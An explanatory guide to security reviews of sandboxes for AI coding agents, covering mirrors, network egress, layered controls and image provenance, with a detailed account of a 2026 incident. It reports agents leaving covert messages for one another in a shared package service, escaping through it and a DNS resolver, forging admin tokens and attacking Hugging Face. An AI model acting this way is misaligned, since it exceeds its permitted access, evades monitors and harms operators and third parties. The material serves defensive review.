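# Security Review of Sandboxed Execution Environments for AI Agents

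## What does a security review of an agent's sandbox cover?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that run commands, edit files or call other services. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then picks the next action. Some of those actions will be wrong or harmful, so operators often confine them to a sandbox, a restricted part of a computer system where code has limited access to files, networks and other programs. In a security review, a reviewer checks whether those limits hold by examining the sandbox, the machine it runs on, the services it depends on, the secrets accessible from it and the software that starts and stops it.

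A reviewer can learn little about an agent's isolation from the word "sandbox" alone. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex restricts commands through the operating system, that Claude Code does so only if the user turns the feature on, and that OpenCode has no such sandbox. In OpenCode's source code, "sandbox" means a second working copy of a repository. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) points to ToolEmu, a research tool whose "sandbox" is a language model that makes up plausible tool results. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most people who use coding agents run no sandbox.

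### From request to action

Suppose a user asks an agent to run a project's tests. The agent program (also called the harness or runtime) sends the model a text containing standing instructions, the request, descriptions of the available tools and the history so far. The model returns text. If that text contains a tool call, meaning a tool's name and arguments, the agent program parses it, runs the tool, adds the output to the history and calls the model again. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a loop that stops when the model signals that it has finished or after a maximum number of steps.

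An agent's model can act on files only through other software, which treats the model's text as instructions. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) places an agent's security boundary in a different place from a chatbot's because output that a chatbot would only display can become a command, a file change or a call to a remote service.

An agent's tools often run outside the agent program. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which the agent program runs outside the sandbox and calls it through a narrow interface that takes a name and an input and returns a string. Anthropic had first put everything in one container, where a hidden instruction could expose credentials just by getting the model to read its own environment. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a similar split. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*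 documentation, the main process handles the tool call and the shell command runs in a separate environment.

The command then starts other programs. A test runner launches scripts, and the scripts open files and network connections by asking the kernel, the core of the operating system. These requests don't pass through the agent program. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* concludes that checking the tool call is insufficient, because the check covers the command but not the processes it starts. The output matters too, because whatever the tests print goes back into the model's input, next to the user's instructions.

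### The parts of the environment

The example from here on is an invented coding agent that a company sells. For each job, the agent copies a customer's repository, installs the packages the project needs, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that a developer can accept or reject. Forty runs, for different customers, share a machine with 64 GiB of memory, so an even split would give each run 1.6 GiB and leave nothing for the machine itself. Every run has a shell, a pull-request tool and a Git token, which is a secret that gives its holder access to the repository. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar real arrangement, in which Codex-style agents get one cloud sandbox per task, with its own copy of the files, network restrictions and resource quotas.

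The execution environment is everything involved in running the agent's code and tool calls, including the forty sandboxes and the host, which is the shared machine with its operating system. A sandbox might be a container, which is a group of processes that has a restricted view of the system and normally shares the host's kernel, or a microVM, which is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A mount makes a directory available inside a sandbox, and egress is traffic leaving the sandbox. The control plane is the set of services that create, configure, monitor and stop the sandboxes. Teardown is the end of a run, when those services should revoke the run's access and remove what it left behind.

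All forty runs get their packages from one package mirror, an internal service that fetches and stores packages so that the sandboxes do not need to contact public registries. Packages are one kind of artifact, which is any file the environment loads to run or configure itself. Container images, tools and model files are also artifacts. A reviewer can check an artifact by comparing its digest, a fixed-length value computed from its content, with the expected value to detect any change. The reviewer can also look for the artifact's provenance, a verifiable record of where the file came from and how it was built.

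A credential proxy is a service outside the sandbox that adds a secret to approved requests, so that the agent never holds the secret. Transitive reach means everything the agent could affect, either directly or through the services it can contact. In the example, this includes the mirror and, through it, perhaps thirty-nine other runs.

### One component or the whole system

Most published analysis covers a single component. *AI Code Sandboxes* compares sandbox engines, the software that enforces isolation, by how much of the host they expose, what information they leak, their record of known vulnerabilities and how quickly their makers patch them. *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime that checks an agent's actions against a policy. The paper assumes that the operating system, file permissions and process isolation all work as documented, and it leaves a compromised host or kernel out of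 scope. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) also treats the host operating system and the servers that run the model as trusted.

These choices are reasonable, since nobody can analyse a component without holding something else fixed. But what is assumed in one analysis may be unresolved in another, so a company can buy a well-studied engine and a well-studied runtime without anyone checking that the engine provides what the runtime relies on. In the example, one reviewer might confirm that a run cannot read the host's disk, and another that the mirror serves exactly the files it has stored. Neither would check whether one customer's run can get a bad package stored in the mirror and served to other customers. Checking that requires a review of the whole system. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, which draws on a year of attacks by the company's own test team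 against deployed agents, similarly reports that some of the failures the team found will not show up when testers evaluate the model alone, and need multi-step tests across complete tasks.

### The comparison with operating systems

Pirch and colleagues compare the model to a user of an operating system, the agent program to the kernel, tools to system calls (requests that programs make to the kernel) and the model's context to memory. Operating system designers have long assumed that users can be careless, deceived or malicious, so they put enforcement in a layer beneath the user, where the user's behaviour cannot change it.

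Many current agents lack that lower layer. In the OpenClaw family, open-source assistants that run on a user's own machine, the researchers often found the model's loop, tool execution, memory handling and file access in one application with a single level of trust. The comparison also fails for data. Hardware can mark a region of memory as not executable, but a model's context mixes instructions with material to be read, and there is no reliable way to mark which text is which.

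They then ran sixteen attacks against four such agents, counting an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts. All sixteen worked on OpenClaw. NemoClaw, which runs the entire agent in a sandbox, protected the agent's code, configuration and credentials, but eleven attacks still succeeded, including reading another user's data and tampering with logs. Presumably the data and logs were inside the sandbox with the attacker. The study left out coding agents on the grounds that their environments are more tightly controlled, so the counts are weak evidence about the example system, but its sandbox, too, protects only what is outside it.

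A system running a coding agent contains two kernels in this sense, the agent program and the operating system's kernel. The agent program can block a pull request, but it cannot block a file access by a script that the test runner started. Only the real kernel, or another layer beneath the script, can do that. A reviewer has to know which of the two is supposed to enforce each limit.

### What the environment must withstand

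An agent can cause harm by mistake, without any attacker. It can misread a request and delete the wrong directory, or try to install a package that does not exist because the model made up its name. *SideKernel* lists malware that arrives through such invented names among the risks of coding agents, since anyone can register the name and wait for an agent to install the package.

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the model reads. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, call it direct when the user is the attacker and indirect when the attacker supplies material that the agent processes. The indirect form is the main worry here because a coding agent reads so much text written by strangers. NVIDIA's list of sources includes repositories, pull requests, git histories, the agent's own configuration files and replies from tool servers. Chhabra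 and colleagues cite work in which attackers had a 50% success rate against eight different defences after adapting to them.

A malicious package can do damage without fooling the model. Package managers commonly run scripts that come with a package, so third-party code may run before the first test starts. *Sandlock* (2026) therefore assumes that an attacker may have influenced package scripts, downloaded files, tool outputs and generated commands. Microsoft describes a newer variant in which an attacker puts plain-language instructions in a tool description or prompt template without changing any executable file.

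Agents also exceed their tasks when nobody has misled them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other government agencies co-wrote, describes an agent told to maximise uptime that turns off security updates to avoid restarts. OpenAI's agents went much further in July 2026, when, according to the company, they attacked the model-hosting firm Hugging Face.

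Finally, the review covers the risks that one customer's run poses to other customers. If isolation fails, the run can read another customer's source code. Even if isolation holds, it can use up the host's memory or leave something harmful in the shared mirror. The customer may also be the attacker, since anyone who can buy the service can supply a repository.

### Why the reviewer assumes hostile code

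*Secure Agent Harness Execution*, from the security vendor CrowdStrike, recommends treating the agent as untrusted code, whether the risky behaviour comes from the model, from injected content or from a defect in the agent program. When a process in the sandbox tries to open a file, the kernel receives the same request whether the cause was a mistake, an injection or a package script, so a limit that stops a determined attacker will also stop a clumsy agent. The reverse does not hold, because an instruction to stay out of other directories may restrain a cooperative model but has no effect on an install script.

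Better models do not remove the need for limits enforced outside the model. Pirch and colleagues repeated their tests on IronClaw, a security-minded relative of OpenClaw, with several models. When asked for another user's secret, the weaker models revealed it, while GPT-5.5 returned a redacted version but still carried out the underlying lookup. Such restraint is welcome, but it varies with the model and the wording, so a reviewer can't count it as a boundary. *SoK* (2026) calls the model an "untrusted code generator" but also lists its weights and system prompt among the components on which security depends. The first, stricter view seems right for the execution environment, whose limits should not depend on the model's weights or system prompt.

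The assumption overlooks harm done through permitted actions. The agent's job includes opening pull requests, and a pull request can carry a backdoor or a copied secret out of an intact sandbox. NVIDIA's guidance leaves inaccurate or manipulated output out of scope, as the user's responsibility. That is fair for a guide to sandboxing, but the reviewer should find out whether any user has accepted that responsibility.

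### What the reviewer collects first

Testing goes badly without an inventory. For the example system it might begin like this.

| Collect | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Things whose loss, exposure or alteration would do harm | Source code, Git tokens, stored packages, host memory, logs |
| Trust boundaries | Points where data or requests pass between parts that the operator trusts to different degrees | Model to agent program; sandbox to kernel; sandbox to mirror; pull-request tool to Git service |
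| Data flows | What crosses each boundary, and which way | Repository and packages in; test output to the model; pull request out |
| Owners | Whoever can change a part and answers for its risk | Teams running the host, the mirror and the agent program; the customer, for repository settings |
| Configuration | Settings in force on the running system | Mounts, network rules, token permissions, memory limits, versions |
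| Claims | Security statements that a test could disprove | "One run cannot read another run's files" |

A list of assets can easily be too narrow, because it needs to include the powers available inside the sandbox as well as secrets. For example, documentation from the container company Docker describes a connection to the host's SSH agent, a program that holds a user's private keys, as one trust boundary of its agent sandboxes. Processes in the sandbox can use that program to sign things but can't obtain the keys. Microsoft would also list plugins, tool servers, prompt templates and tool descriptions, with fixed versions, alongside the usual code dependencies.

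A security review also covers information that nobody thought of as an asset. UK AISI put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox with no external network access except through internal proxies to language models, and told it to find out what it could about its surroundings. From what it could read there, including domain names in network settings and certificates, the agent identified the institute, inferred the operator's full name and worked out part of the cloud infrastructure. This was only one agent, and it had been told to look, but repeating the exercise takes little effort. In its guidance on evaluations, UK AISI also divides isolation into tooling, host and network. Reviewers can use these categories to quickly spot an inventory that lists only firewall rules and omits tools.

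Ownership and configuration details tend to become outdated. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an invented procurement agent whose permissions the organisation reviewed only at first deployment, even though other agents gradually came to rely on it. The Directorate advises organisations to name the risk owner in their policies and to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A service that holds forty tokens for other companies' source code is hard to reconcile with that second recommendation.

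Reviewers usually have to rewrite security claims before they can test them. "Network access is restricted" might mean that the sandbox can contact only certain addresses, but *Sandlock* points out that an attacker's service may answer at the same address as an approved one. A testable claim specifies who is acting, what they attempt and which boundary should stop them. For example, a process in one customer's run cannot read a file that another customer's run created, even after that run has ended. A reviewer can test this claim with two test accounts and a marker file.

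## How can a sandbox fail when every part has passed review?

A reviewer can confirm every claim about the sandbox and still miss a path that runs through something outside it. In the example system, a firewall stops the sandbox from contacting the internet, but the sandbox can contact the package mirror, and the mirror can contact the internet. Each setting makes sense for its own component. But if the agent can get the mirror to send a request to an address the agent chooses, the agent has internet access.

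When operators write an allowlist, which is the list of destinations that a sandbox may contact, they usually judge each entry by the data that could leave through it. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) points out a risk they tend to overlook, which is that an agent that takes over an allowed destination can also reach whatever that destination can reach.

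### Transitive reach as a graph

A reviewer can find these paths by drawing the environment as a directed graph, where each point is a part of the environment and an arrow, or edge, runs from A to B if A can control B or make it act. The agent's transitive reach is every point the reviewer can get to by following arrows from the agent.

In the example, one chain goes from run A to the mirror to the internet. Another could carry a bad package from run A to the mirror to another customer's run B. The arrow from the mirror to run B is easy to miss because run B opens the connection to request a package, so a firewall log shows only a run contacting a mirror. But run B executes the package's install scripts, so anyone who can change the stored package controls part of what run B does. If all forty runs can write to the mirror, each can affect the other thirty-nine, which makes 40 × 39 = 1,560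 routes from one run to another, and a rule that blocks traffic between sandboxes stops none of them.

A chain of arrows in the graph does not always give the agent a usable route. If the mirror accepts only a package name and version, and always fetches from the same registry, a run can make it send a request but can't choose where the request goes. It therefore helps to draw the graph twice, once as designed and once for the worst case. For the worst case, the reviewer assumes the agent has taken over every service it can contact, and adds whatever those services' permissions and network access would then allow. GitLab similarly advises treating any internal service that untrusted code can contact as if it faced the internet. This approach overstates the danger from services with no flaws, but a reviewer can't tell in advance which services those are.

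For the example system, the reviewer might go through the edges like this.

| Edge | Does the job need it? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Run to mirror, downloading packages | Yes | Keep, for download requests only |
| Run to mirror, uploading files or creating directories | No | Remove |
| Run to the mirror's administrative functions | No | Remove |
| Mirror to any internet address | No | Replace with the registries that the mirror serves |
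| Mirror to other customers' runs, through stored packages | Partly | Keep, but stop one run's requests from changing what another receives |
| Run to name resolver to outside servers | Rarely | Answer only for approved names |
| Run or mirror to the cloud metadata service | No | Remove |
| Run to control plane | No | Remove |

Removing write access to the mirror is probably the most worthwhile change, since it eliminates most of the 1,560 routes and customers lose nothing. Some routes may remain, because a mirror that fetches packages on demand stores each new package a run requests, so even a download can leave a trace that another run could detect.

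### What a network review checks

Most network designs deny by default, meaning the firewall blocks every connection that the allowlist does not permit. But a rule may not be in force where its author thinks it is. As well as reading the rules, the reviewer should open a shell in a running sandbox and try connections that should fail, to both internal and public addresses.

Even a sandbox with an empty allowlist often has access to a name resolver, the service that turns a domain name into a network address. The resolver may forward queries it cannot answer to outside servers, which makes it a narrow channel to the internet. An internal research model at OpenAI used such a channel on 20 September 2026, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). The model had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and its search tool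 returned nothing useful. It tried to contact search engines directly and failed, then sent questions to a public chatbot through the resolver. In response, OpenAI limited queries to approved domains and record types and added blocks at two independent layers. A reviewer can check for this weakness by looking up a name in a domain they own from inside the sandbox and seeing whether the query arrives.

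Machines rented from a cloud provider can usually query a metadata service at a fixed internal address for information about themselves and often for temporary credentials. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes agents obtaining credentials this way from Hugging Face's machines. In one case the credentials let an agent read details of a single machine and its workload, but their narrow permissions meant that the system denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. A reviewer should also test access from the mirror, since a service that fetches addresses on request may fetch internal ones. On 12 June, agents got OpenAI's package service to query its own internal interface.

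A private link connects two cloud networks without crossing the public internet. Internet firewall rules may not cover it, and the network at the far end may have its own internet access. OpenAI's sandboxes had private links to a web cache, a service that fetches and stores web pages for models. OpenAI deleted those links after the July incident. The reviewer needs to get a list of private links from the cloud account, because tests run inside the sandbox will find only the links the tester thinks to try.

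The reviewer also needs to know who can create new links. On 19 July, agents with access tokens for OpenAI's cloud services set up public load balancers, which pass incoming traffic to servers, and may have exposed some internal infrastructure to the internet. A graph of the system drawn before that run would not have included those links.

GitLab recommends blocking every mirror function that clients never use when downloading packages, including administration, configuration and the renewal of access tokens. It also recommends allowing outbound connections from the mirror only to the registries it serves. Something other than the mirror should enforce both limits, because an agent that controls the mirror can change its settings.

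Even then, a list of approved registries offers limited protection, because many registries let users upload files. In July the agents kept credentials and attack files in a user's account on an outside storage platform. They also got OpenAI's package service to fetch a container image from that account and store it under a trusted image's name. If the platform had been on the service's list of approved registries, the list would not have blocked the download.

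Reviewers should give the same attention to services that exist for the operator's benefit. After July, OpenAI reduced the connections from its training environment but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, then had its own agents attack those that remained. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", which gave them limited forms of internet access. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September training guidelines advised developers to attack-test every service a model could reach.

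### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's research environment had much in common with the example system. Each run had its own container, and many runs had no internet access. The runs got packages through Artifactory, JFrog's package manager, which OpenAI hosted itself. The account below draws mostly on OpenAI's technical report and its shorter *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so it relies largely on the company's investigation of itself. CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research separately examined the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July.

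The boundary between runs failed first. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed for its task, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. By the next day, other agents had begun to find such notes. The agents did not need to exploit a flaw to leave them, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential that let them write files. A test that wrote a marker file in one run and looked for it in another would have exposed the problem.

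On 26 May, agents got through the internet boundary by making Artifactory send requests to outside addresses. Around that time, an internal team noticed the messages and the internet access, but the leaders who handled the next stage did not learn how significant they were. A month later, agents working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, became administrators of Artifactory.

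Heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. On 5 July, OpenAI found evidence that someone had gained administrator access and took the service offline. On 5 and 6 July, staff removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions they knew of and restricted the requests agents could make. According to the technical report's log, a rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. The shorter account lists the rebuild under 8 July, so its readers can't tell how long the repaired service ran before it failed. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

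The repair changed little in the graph. Runs could still contact Artifactory, and Artifactory could still contact the internet. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, so a quick test might well have suggested that the repair had worked. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, an agent opened a public bug-tracking page. The boundary between runs failed again later that day. The shared credential was gone, but runs could still write to Artifactory because it let them create directories without any credential, and the agents put messages in the directory names.

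A test that repeated the June attack would have passed. It would have been more useful to test the original claims that no run can reach an outside address by any route and that no run can leave anything where another run will find it.

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine underneath its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, as intended. But the controls had to allow traffic for the package service, Artifactory, and the agent then got out through it.

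On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. From 11 to 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of the company's production workers. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines that operators manage together. They went from running code in one worker to having high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

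Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about different activity. By then, agents had gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, partly by using keys that earlier runs had left behind.

In both May and September, agents began looking for other routes when they lacked something their task required. ExploitGym created the same pressure on a larger scale. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A test with only solvable jobs may never give the agent a reason to try the boundary, so a review of the example system should include jobs that the agent cannot finish within its limits, such as a project that depends on a package the mirror does not have.

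### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, required microVMs for all workloads in the affected environment and initially denied them all outbound network access. It also blocked their access to Artifactory, and later removed the service from that environment. In its research clusters, OpenAI paused frontier models wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then assessed the workloads individually. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI also removed other potentially vulnerable shared services, and a significant number of workloads were still waiting for upgraded environments in mid-August.

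The new design runs high-risk or untrusted model code in virtual machines and restricts its network access with two independent sets of controls, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. OpenAI also said it was isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes could still contact. Other controls aim to stop a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits.

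OpenAI then replaced live internet access during frontier training with an "offline world", a stored collection of web pages that models can search and browse. The resolver failure of 20 September was a way out of this offline world, and OpenAI paused frontier training again until 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the offline world and the company's attack tests against it. Some outside connections remain because OpenAI needs them to operate and monitor its experiments.

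In those tests, OpenAI gave teams of agents the code and configuration details of isolated copies of its infrastructure, and the agents found ways to escape from virtual machines. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents also exchanged messages by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. No network rule covers this connection between runs, and the forty runs in the example may have it too, since they share a machine.

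OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). This is narrower than saying there was no route. Diario TI adds that outside evaluators had not verified all of the fixes.

### Why layers must fail independently

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had three layers of containment by November: privilege-restricting sandboxes, virtual machines, and network perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Multiple layers provide less protection if one event can defeat more than one of them.

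Suppose that there are two layers, and a common cause defeats both with probability c. If the common cause does not occur, each layer fails with probability p, independently of the other. Both layers then fail either because of the common cause, with probability c, or because it did not occur and each failed separately, with probability (1 − c) × p × p. The total is

joint failure = c + (1 − c)p²

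If p is 1% and the layers have no common cause of failure, both fail 0.01% of the time. With the same p and c = 0.5%, both fail about 0.51% of the time, roughly fifty times as often. Halving p to 0.5% lowers that rate only to about 0.50%, as does adding a third layer that the same common cause defeats. Halving c instead lowers it to about 0.26%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or c for a system like the example.

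The package mirror could easily be such a common cause. Suppose the example company has a firewall at the sandbox and a second one, from another manufacturer, at the edge of the cluster. If both allow traffic to the mirror, and neither restricts where the mirror can connect, an agent that takes over the mirror can get past both. Other common causes include an administrator account that can change both sets of rules and a single configuration file that generates them.

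The formula understates the risk because it treats failure as random, whereas a software flaw works for anyone who knows about it. In the July incident, agents shared what they found, so later agents didn't have to discover it again. An agent with many attempts may also deliberately search for the common cause. The calculation helps reviewers decide what to fix first, but they should not report its result as the probability of an escape.

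A reviewer can check whether two layers are independent by switching off each layer in turn in a test copy of the environment and retrying the forbidden connections. With both layers on, a blocked connection shows only that at least one of them works. OpenAI's report recommends multiple independent controls for each security objective. It also recommends repeated testing, because seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap.

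### Would a correct configuration have been enough?

Some security professionals think the incident reveals less about AI than about a badly built sandbox. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder argues that events would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. He uses a public scoring scheme that rates each layer of a sandbox from 0, for no enforcement, to 4, where the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox. He gives OpenAI's network boundary a 2, which means software enforces the limit and the sandboxed process cannot bypass it from inside, but an operator could reconfigure it. He concedes that too little information was public to score most of the other layers.

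If "properly configured" means that the settings matched the design, OpenAI's account contradicts him. The sandboxes in the evaluation had no direct internet access, and the network controls blocked the direct attempt to reach it on 9 July. The escape used flaws in Artifactory that, according to OpenAI, nobody had known about. The TechRadar article describes the proxy as a service running in the sandbox, but OpenAI describes it as a separate supporting service, so moving it outside would not have helped.

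OpenAI's claim that the flaws were new has some support, though the company has an obvious interest in making it. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and check the patches, and GitLab cites a public vulnerability number for the one that gave agents administrator rights. But the claim does not fit every step, because on 19 July agents gained control of one of OpenAI's machines through a kernel flaw that was already public.

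Configuration also explains more of the incident than the phrase "previously unknown flaws" suggests. The first message board required only a credential that could write to a shared service, not a flaw. GitLab observes that the package service could contact the whole internet, although it needed only certain registries. An outside firewall that allowed only those registries would have blocked access to the bug-tracking page on 8 July even with the flaw in place. It might not have stopped a determined agent permanently, given what the agents did with the account on the storage platform, but it would have left far fewer destinations within their reach.

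Horatau (2026), a security engineer, makes a better version of the objection in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. He blames the design, which isolated the agents from one another but let all of them contact one shared component that had network access. He adds that designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that someone will eventually break out, and limit the damage in advance. This seems right, and OpenAI's decision to remove Artifactory from the environment is hard to explain otherwise. But his argument is about the whole environment, and a reviewer who looked only at the sandbox's settings would not have seen the problem.

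In other cases, correct settings would have been enough. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a company that tests its models, was running evaluations that were not meant to have internet access when a misconfigured test environment let the models onto the public internet. OpenAI also attributes the September resolver failure to a misconfiguration. A reviewer who tried forbidden connections from inside those sandboxes would have had a good chance of finding both problems. The same test could easily have missed the July route, because the rules allowed the sandbox to connect to Artifactory.

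The example company could go further by removing the agent's network path to the mirror and having a separate process download the project's packages before the agent starts. That would move this part of the boundary from a 2 to a 4 on the TechRadar article's scale. The agent could no longer add a package during a job, which some customers would dislike. The download process would also need its own sandbox, since the customer's repository determines which packages it fetches and their install scripts may run there.

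## Is the software that runs the software that was approved?

If the example company moves package downloads into a separate process, its agents can no longer contact the mirror, but their runs still execute whatever the mirror delivered. An approval usually covers one file that somebody examined, but a run may load a file with the same name weeks later. The reviewer has to find out whether anything besides the name shows that it is the approved file.

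A code review covers only the source code of the company's base image, the container image from which every sandbox starts. Developers keep that code in a repository. A build service turns one revision of it into an image, adds an operating system and the agent's tools, and uploads the result to a registry, a server from which other machines download images. The mirror fetches a copy from the registry. Each host then keeps its own copy in a cache, and a program called the container runtime unpacks that copy and starts the sandbox.

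Attackers have interfered at several of the other stages. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software between its source and its users, lists known cases by stage. At SolarWinds, attackers took over the build platform and added malicious code during each build. At Codecov, attackers used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where users downloaded the product. A researcher also ran mirrors for several popular package registries and could have served malicious packages from them.

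### Tags and digests

An image's tag is a readable label, such as 4.2, which anyone with enough access to the registry can move to different content. A digest depends on the content itself. The Open Container Initiative (OCI), which maintains the standard image format, defines it as

digest = algorithm name + ":" + encode(H(content))

where H is a hash function, normally SHA-256, chosen so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. An image also has a manifest, a short file that lists the digest and size of each part of the image. Changing one byte in any part changes that part's digest, which changes the manifest and therefore the manifest's own digest. The company can identify the whole image by that one value.

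Suppose the company approves the image agent-base:4.2 on Monday and records its digest, which begins 3f9c. On Wednesday someone uploads different content, with a digest beginning b871, and moves the tag 4.2 to it. On Thursday a new host fetches agent-base:4.2 through the mirror and receives the new content.

| What the host asks for | Digest it expects | Digest it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
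| Tag 4.2 | b871, supplied by the mirror | b871 | Accepts the new content |
| Digest recorded at approval on Monday | 3f9c | b871 | Rejects the new content |
| Digest copied from the mirror on Thursday | b871 | b871 | Accepts the new content |

A host that requests an image by tag may well check its digest, but the mirror supplies both the digest and the image, so the check can detect only accidental damage. Pinning means requesting a fixed digest, and it works here only if the company recorded that digest before the change. Pinning the image after the change makes matters worse, because the hosts will keep requesting the bad version and will reject the approved one if the mirror's operator restores it.

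According to the OCI specification, a digest protects content from an insecure source only if the digest itself arrived securely. Under an older Docker registry specification, in a copy kept by openSUSE, clients should also check content against the digest they asked for, not the one the server returns.

Attackers can corrupt a mirror in ways that a careless check misses. Infosecurity Magazine reported in August 2026 that Oligo Security had found two flaws in Artifactory that let anonymous or low-privileged users change the information about a package without changing the package itself. One flaw gave access to files that Artifactory uses for image indexes and for the signing keys of npm, the JavaScript package manager. A company that gets its expected digests and keys from the mirror has nothing independent to compare the packages with.

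During the July incident, agents used a flaw in Artifactory's image cache (CVE-2026-66384) to replace a trusted image with their own, although OpenAI found no evidence that another workload pulled or ran the replacement. A host that requested the trusted image by a previously recorded digest should have rejected the replacement.

Caches can also hide a moved tag from the reviewer. Kubernetes is a widely used system that runs containers across many machines. According to *Images*, a page in its documentation, a host by default reuses its local copy of an image with a tag such as 4.2. In the example, hosts that fetched the image on Monday would still run the approved version on Thursday, while new hosts would run the other one. A reviewer who inspected only one long-running host would see nothing wrong. It's better to compare the digests of the images running on every host with the approval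 record.

### What signatures and attestations add

Matching digests show that two files are identical, but not who made them. To show where a file came from, its publisher can sign the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed the content. That person may not be the key's rightful owner, and even the owner may not have looked at the content before signing it.

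OpenAI's agents demonstrated the difference with access tokens, which Artifactory also protects with signatures. On 13 July, the agents obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens. With it, they could make tokens that the service accepted and that no signature check could distinguish from real ones.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, reduces reliance on long-lived keys. It can issue a short-lived certificate that ties a signature to an identity, such as an email account or a particular build process, and record the signature in a public log. The verifier must still specify which identity it expects. A rule that accepts any valid Sigstore signature offers almost no protection, because an attacker can get a certificate for their own identity. The log helps only if somebody watches it for signatures that the identity's owner did not make.

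An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact. In the format of in-toto, another open-source project, it contains the artifact's digest and a claim of a stated type. In a build attestation, the claim is that a certain build service made the image from a certain revision of the source code. Software can check this provenance claim automatically.

How far such a claim can be trusted depends on who could have forged it. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero. At level 1, provenance exists but is trivial to forge, so it mostly helps to catch mistakes. At level 2, a hosted build platform creates and signs the provenance, which protects the artifact from changes after the build. Level 3 adds protection during the build by requiring the platform to stop builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing key away from the build steps.

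SLSA describes forging level 3 provenance as "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries". That may be too optimistic for a build platform that agents can contact, given the new flaws agents found in July. The example company should build its base image on a platform that no customer's run can contact, and keep the signing key there.

Even perfect provenance does not show that code is harmless. SLSA does not cover producers who intend to publish malicious software, and it does not assess whether developers wrote secure code. An artifact's level also does not cover the packages inside it. SLSA's dependency track was still in development when version 1.2 was released in November (SLSA, 2025), so a reviewer who sees "Build level 3" on an image has to check each package it contains separately. Provenance checks can establish that the code that runs is the code that was approved, but this has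 little value if nobody reviewed the code before approving it.

### Reproducible builds and bills of materials

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source, with the same tools and settings, gets an identical file. If the build of its base image were reproducible, the company could run it on two platforms with different administrators and compare the digests. A mismatch would expose an attack like the one on SolarWinds, in which the attackers compromised the build platform and left the source code clean. The comparison would not catch malicious source code, because both platforms would build the same malicious image. Many builds also differ for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp in the output, and removing those differences can take a lot of work. That work is probably worth doing first for the base image, because all forty runs share it.

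A software bill of materials lists the components in an artifact. SLSA compares it to the ingredient label on food, with provenance as the evidence that makes the label credible. When someone reports a malicious package, the company can search its lists to find the affected images without unpacking each one, though the lists do not block anything by themselves. They should cover packages installed during runs as well as those in the base image.

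### Packages installed during a run

The base image may change once a week, but every job installs packages. A lockfile records the exact version of each package a project uses, including packages that other packages need, and usually a digest for each. An installer that follows the lockfile strictly will refuse any package that is not listed or whose content has changed. Without a lockfile, a request for "version 2 or later" can install different code in two jobs run on the same day.

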